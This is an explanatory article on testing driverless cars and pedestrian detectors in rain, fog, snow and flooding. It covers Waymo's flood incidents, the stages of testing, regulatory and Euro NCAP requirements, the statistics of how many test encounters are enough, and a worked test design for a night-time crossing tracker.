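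These suspensions are mainly about flooding, which is a different problem from poor visibility because a car can have a clear view of a flooded road and still misjudge whether it can cross. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be impassable, but instead of stopping it "proceeded at reduced speed", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

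Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, while it developed a permanent fix, updated its maps and tightened its weather-related operating limits (NHTSA, 2026). In May, the company was still working on its flooded-road detection when it paused service in Atlanta after another incident with an empty car, according to Quartz's *Waymo suspends freeway rides, pauses Atlanta service* (2026). It also paused service in Dallas and Houston because severe weather was forecast. Waymo eventually suspended service in five cities and planned to monitor the weather and the roads before resuming, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

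On November 18, 2026, Waymo stopped service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck at flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later it paused service across the Bay Area, this time before the next storm arrived, because of forecasts of heavy rain and unusually high tides. City officials had also asked people to avoid nonessential travel, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

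Weather limits therefore produce their own misses and false alarms. The first November pause came too late for the cars that were already stuck. The second took every Waymo car in the region off the road, including those that would have driven only on dry streets. Better local information would reduce both errors, but official weather stations are often far from the roads. Waymo (2022) cites a station on Mount Umunhum, south of San Francisco Bay, at about 1,080 m above sea level. Most clouds in the area lie between about 460 and 760 m, so the station is above the fog a car might be driving through.

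Operators can use a forecast to keep a fleet off the road before a storm, but a forecast can't predict when the sun will come out from behind a building, so each car still needs its own detector. A driverless car also needs somewhere to go once the detector raises an alarm, since nobody on board can take over. Stopping in a traffic lane in fog would put the car in the way of drivers behind, who can't see far either.

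## How developers test under realistic conditions

An operator can set sensible weather limits only if it knows how its system performs within them. To find out, developers usually run a series of tests, starting with old recordings and ending with a limited public service. The later tests are closer to everyday use but slower and harder to repeat.

Waymo's preparation for winter illustrates most of these stages. The main source is the company's own account, *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025). It gives no failure rates, so it is evidence of what Waymo tested, but not of how well the cars did.

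### Replaying recordings

Replay means running new software on sensor data that cars recorded earlier. If last month's version missed a pedestrian in sleet, engineers can check within minutes whether the new version detects that pedestrian. They can also run it on thousands of other recordings to see whether the change caused new errors.

Replaying a recorded drive tests detection well but tests the resulting driving poorly, because the recording doesn't change with the software's decisions. If the new version brakes at 4 m/s² where the old one kept a steady speed, after two seconds the car would be 8 m behind its recorded position, and the remaining frames would show the street from the wrong place.

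Recordings also cover only the weather the fleet has driven through, captured with the cameras it had at the time. If cars save data only when their software reports something unusual, the archive will contain few of the hazards the software missed.

### Simulated weather

A simulator generates new sensor data as the car moves, so the scene can respond to braking and steering. Waymo used one to prepare for rare events such as the early 2025 snowfall in New Orleans, which the company calls a once-in-100-year event. Engineers can repeat a snowy drive at any time of year, with different traffic and deeper snow.

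The difference between simulated and real conditions is called the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) notes that one test can combine simulated and real parts. For example, a real car on an empty track can react to virtual traffic, or a car's real computer can process simulated sensor data. The result is most trustworthy for the parts that were real.

In bad weather, the sensor data matters most and is hard to simulate. In a study of several companies, *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), practitioners said that a simulator good enough for testing planning or control may still be unsuitable for testing perception. They mentioned differences in reflections, materials and sensor behaviour.

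A simulation also can't test what its makers left out. *FogDrive* (2026), a computer-generated driving dataset with fog at three calibrated densities, degrades the camera and lidar data but deliberately leaves the radar data clean. It does not yet have labels for pedestrians, so a test on it can't measure how many pedestrians a system misses in fog. *FogDrive* recommends checking any result against real measurements before applying it to real fog.

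### Rain and fog chambers

In a weather chamber, real water falls between a real sensor and its target, so developers don't have to model how drops scatter light. The operator sets a rain rate in millimetres per hour and can repeat it on demand. But the rain that falls may not match the set rate, and the drops may differ from natural ones.

Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, examined both problems on a single-lane test track with overhead nozzles. They set the nozzles to "drizzle" and measured the rain at 45 points across a 7.2 m by 2.4 m area. They compared the drops' sizes and speeds with those in about 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain. They also aimed a lidar at a dummy 20 m away and compared the readings with those from the same type of lidar and dummy in real rain.

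The table shows six paths along the lane. A realism score of 1 would mean that the drops matched natural rain perfectly.

| Path | Average rain, mm/h | Realism of drops | Lidar readings compared with real rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 0.49 | Too many echoes from the dummy |
| II | 15.8 | 0.23 | Near or below the low end of the range |
| III | 15.2 | 0.25 | Near or below the low end of the range |
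| IV | 11.3 | 0.43 | Close |
| V | 6.4 | 0.69 | Too many echoes from the dummy |
| VI | 8.9 | 0.46 | Close |

All of these rates are moderate or heavy rain by forecasting standards. Only two of the six paths gave lidar readings close to those in real rain. Paths I and V would make a lidar look better than it is, while paths II and III could make it look worse. Path V had the most natural drops but still gave unrealistic readings, so measuring the drops alone isn't enough to validate a chamber.

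The study covers one facility, one rain setting and one type of sensor. It counts echoes and measures their strength but doesn't test whether a detector would have found the dummy. It therefore can't show how often chamber results in general agree with road results.

Other facilities have similar problems with their settings. Xia and colleagues cite measurements from the European ROADVIEW project, in which a setting of 50 mm/h produced about 31 mm/h at the CARISSMA facility. At the PAVIN chamber, a setting of 175 mm/h produced about 139 mm/h, but a setting of 17 mm/h produced about 19 mm/h. In another chamber test, a lidar received more echoes from its target at 120 mm/h than at somewhat lower rates, apparently because the operators had changed the nozzles.

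Chambers are also short. An object 20 m away in fog with β = 0.15 per metre keeps 5% of its contrast, the same share as an object 60 m away in fog with β = 0.05 per metre. But a pedestrian at 20 m covers nine times as many pixels as one at 60 m, so a detector could pass in the chamber and still miss a pedestrian on the road at the same contrast.

### Closed tracks

On a closed track, engineers can test the whole car, including its tyres and brakes. They can move a pedestrian dummy into the car's path at the same moment in every run, and nobody gets hurt if the car fails to stop. Waymo uses closed courses for extreme cases such as losing grip on ice. Its software is meant to distinguish snow, slush, ice and clear road, and to slow the car when it detects poor grip.

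The weakness of track tests is that developers know the test conditions in advance. Palao, Schram and colleagues write in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that a system optimised for a narrow set of tests may score well but perform worse after small, realistic changes. Track tests also seldom include the salt and slush that build up on a car during three hours on a motorway.

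### Supervised driving in snow

The next step is to drive on public roads with a trained person ready to take over. By October 2025 Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, mainly in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It started driving in Minneapolis on November 20, according to Waymo (2025). In Philadelphia, people drove the cars at first, and the cars began driving themselves in December with a driver still on board, according to PhillyVoice.

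Testing on public roads can reveal problems that developers didn't think to simulate. Waymo said it was learning how each city responds to snow, including road closures and maintenance, and how to charge its cars efficiently in freezing weather. It told Westword that the winter had brought heavy lake-effect snow to the Midwest and freezing rain to the Northeast.

But developers can't control when bad weather occurs. Denver7 reported that Denver had an unusually mild winter for snow. Waymo replied that what one car learns benefits the whole fleet. That is a reasonable argument for training, since the cars share software, but snow in Minneapolis doesn't test how the software performs on Denver's streets.

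When a supervising driver intervenes, some outcomes also remain unknown. If the driver brakes for a pedestrian, nobody knows whether the car would have braked half a second later. Engineers can continue the scene in a simulator, but the answer depends on how realistic the simulator is.

On March 3, 2026, Waymo released videos of its cars driving in snow in several cities. The Philadelphia clip shows a freshly ploughed, lightly dusted street, while the clips from New York, Denver and Detroit show harder conditions. The videos show that the cars handled those streets on those occasions. As with other demonstration footage, the numbers of attempts and takeovers would be more informative.

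### Opening a service in stages

In September 2026 Waymo began gradually opening driverless rides to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Denver averages about 56 inches of snow a year, while Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city, averages less than five. Waymo did not say whether its cars would carry passengers in snow, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. The company has said the cars are designed to stop safely when conditions deteriorate.

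By November, Waymo and Tesla were both bringing robotaxis to the Detroit area. WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) still described snow and ice there as a test the cars had yet to face. Waymo has clearly done a lot of winter testing, but its published account doesn't show how reliably a car drives in heavy snow with nobody at the wheel.

Developers can use a limited service to learn what happens when no driver can take over, and the cars eventually encounter rare conditions. Waymo had served San Francisco for years when several of its cars got stuck on flooded streets in November 2026, as Campbell reported. Passengers and other road users bear some of the risk at this stage, so it is a bad time to discover a problem that an earlier test could have found. If an operator pauses service for every storm, as it often should, months of safe service provide no evidence about how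 the cars handle storms.

### What outside tests require

Developers choose most of these tests themselves, but regulators and consumer organisations set some. The US safety standard FMVSS 127 requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises its main requirements. These vehicles must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. They must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

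The standard tests braking for pedestrians in darkness but not in bad weather. Its 2024 test procedure uses a dry road and excludes testing in rain or snow, when fog or smoke affects visibility, or when the car would be driving towards a low sun.

Most manufacturers have until September 1, 2029, to comply with the US automatic emergency braking mandate. On November 24, 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed moving the deadline to September 1, 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*), but the proposal is not final. The agency said that in preliminary tests, cars from the 2025 model year had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It is also asking for data on unnecessary braking.

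*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. Both sides can cite the poor test results, which suggest that manufacturers need more time but also that the cars now on sale leave pedestrians exposed at night.

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings for European buyers, tests night-time braking in more detail. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) includes a test in which a car approaches an adult walking along an unlit road. The car must brake automatically at 10 to 60 km/h, and at 50 to 80 km/h the test also covers driver warnings. The car uses low beams unless automatic high beams are standard equipment. In other night tests, an adult walks or runs across the road, or a child steps out from behind an obstruction.

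Each of these night tests is worth as many points as its daytime version, but together they account for less than 4 of the 60 points for avoiding frontal collisions. A car could do badly in all of them and lose little of its score.

Euro NCAP now also rewards cars that cope with variations on its standard tests. Its protocol for a car approaching a braking vehicle used to have four test cases and now has 77 combinations of speed and impact position. According to Palao and colleagues, about 80% of the points are for standard cases, 10% for a wider range of speeds and positions, and 10% for added difficulties. For some of these difficulties, manufacturers predict the car's performance and Euro NCAP checks a random selection, which makes it harder to tune a car to the test.

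A working draft of possible difficulties includes rain, fog and dirty sensors. But Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), the instructions for checking manufacturers' claims, has sections on speed, starting position, clutter, obstruction and glare, but none on rain, fog or snow. A good night-time score is therefore not evidence that a car can detect a pedestrian on a wet night.

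ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation, or when people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. A typical case is a working camera that can't show a pedestrian in fog. The standard doesn't cover faults such as a broken camera cable.

Developers who follow the standard look for conditions that could trigger such hazards, test the known ones and search for unknown ones. They then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard covers rain, snow, fog and glare but sets no fixed weather test or maximum miss rate, so two companies can both follow it and choose very different tests. Xia and colleagues, writing in June 2026, still cite the 2022 edition and add that an ISO group is working on methods for testing sensors in bad weather.

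### How many encounters are enough

Suppose a system misses a share p of the pedestrians it meets, and each encounter is independent. The probability of no misses in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this probability is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a system detects the pedestrian in all 300 test encounters, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%, because a system that missed more than 1% of pedestrians would have less than a 5% chance of detecting all 300. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 encounters without a miss.

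A test that allows no misses often fails good systems. A larger test can allow a few misses and still establish the same bound of 1%.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance that a system with a true miss rate of 0.2% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 87% |
| 3 | 773 | 93% |

The same arithmetic applies to miles. Even if Waymo's cars had driven 50,000 snowy miles without a crash, the upper bound on their crash rate would be about one per 17,000 miles. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per half million miles in all conditions. That many snowy miles are useful for finding problems, but they are far too few to show that the cars crash less often than people.

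These calculations fail if the tester counts frames as encounters. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second contain 300 frames, but if a pedestrian's dark coat makes the detector fail in one frame, it will probably fail in the next. For groups of m related observations, the equivalent number of independent ones is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation within a group. With 300 frames of one pedestrian and ρ = 0.9, the result is 1.1. The whole clip is worth about one encounter.

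Encounters at the same site are also correlated, because they share a camera, a background and street lamps. The next table assumes 300 encounters without a miss and a correlation of 0.1 within each site.

| Sites | Encounters per site | Equivalent independent encounters | Approximate upper bound on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 30 | 10 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 30 | 77 | 3.8% |
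| 3 | 100 | 28 | 10% |

Spreading the same number of encounters over more sites therefore gives a stronger result. A separate claim about rain also needs enough encounters in rain. If only 60 of the 300 encounters were in rain, the bound for rain is about 5% even if all 60 are independent.

### A test for a night-time tracker

Suppose a company wants to sell a camera tracker that keeps traffic lights red until everyone has left a crossing. Before testing it, the company decides that the tracker fails on a person's trip across if it has no bounding box on them for more than one second in total, or if it changes their ID before they reach the far kerb. Each trip counts once, however many frames it lasts.

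The company picks 40 crossings at random from those where it hopes to install the system, and records every night from October to March. It uses nothing from these sites to train the tracker or set its confidence threshold. Holding out only some clips from each site would let the tracker learn the backgrounds, as with wildlife cameras.

A thermal camera beside each ordinary camera records when somebody crosses, so the labels can include people who are invisible in the ordinary video. Readings from a light meter, rain gauge and visibility sensor sort the recordings into four conditions: dry and lit, dry and unlit, rain, and fog. Software then randomly selects ten crossings per site in each condition, for a total of 400 per condition across all sites.

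Developers test the tracker on the computer it will use on the street. They send it every recorded frame at the original rate, keep the original compression, and don't fill in dropped frames. Slow processing lowers the tracker's score, as it does in streaming-HOTA.

The company wants to show that the tracker fails on fewer than 5% of crossings in each condition. With ten crossings per site and a correlation of 0.1 between results at the same site, 400 crossings provide about as much information as 210 independent ones. The tracker then passes if it fails on at most nine of the 400. A tracker with a true failure rate of 1% would almost always pass, one with 3% would pass about a third of the time, and one with 5% would pass about one time in 20. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, so the company has to estimate the actual value from the results and widen the bound if it is higher.

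The company reports a separate result for each condition. If the tracker passes in dry weather and fails in rain, the operator can use it on dry nights and switch to fixed signal timings in rain. If fog is too rare to supply 400 crossings in one winter, the company should report fog as untested instead of adding the few foggy crossings to another group. The company should also run the tracker at the same sites by day, because a site where the tracker fails at noon has a problem other than darkness.

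To measure false alarms, the company uses 400 hours of footage in which nobody is crossing, ten from each site, including nights with blowing leaves and passing headlights. If false alarms were independent, a count of up to 29 would show a rate below one per ten hours. But one swaying branch can cause dozens, so the company sets the limit at 20 and reports the worst site separately.

The company writes down the definitions, software version, confidence threshold and pass marks before anyone runs the tracker on the test footage. If the tracker fails and engineers study the failures to improve it, the 40 sites become training material, and the next version needs a test at new sites.
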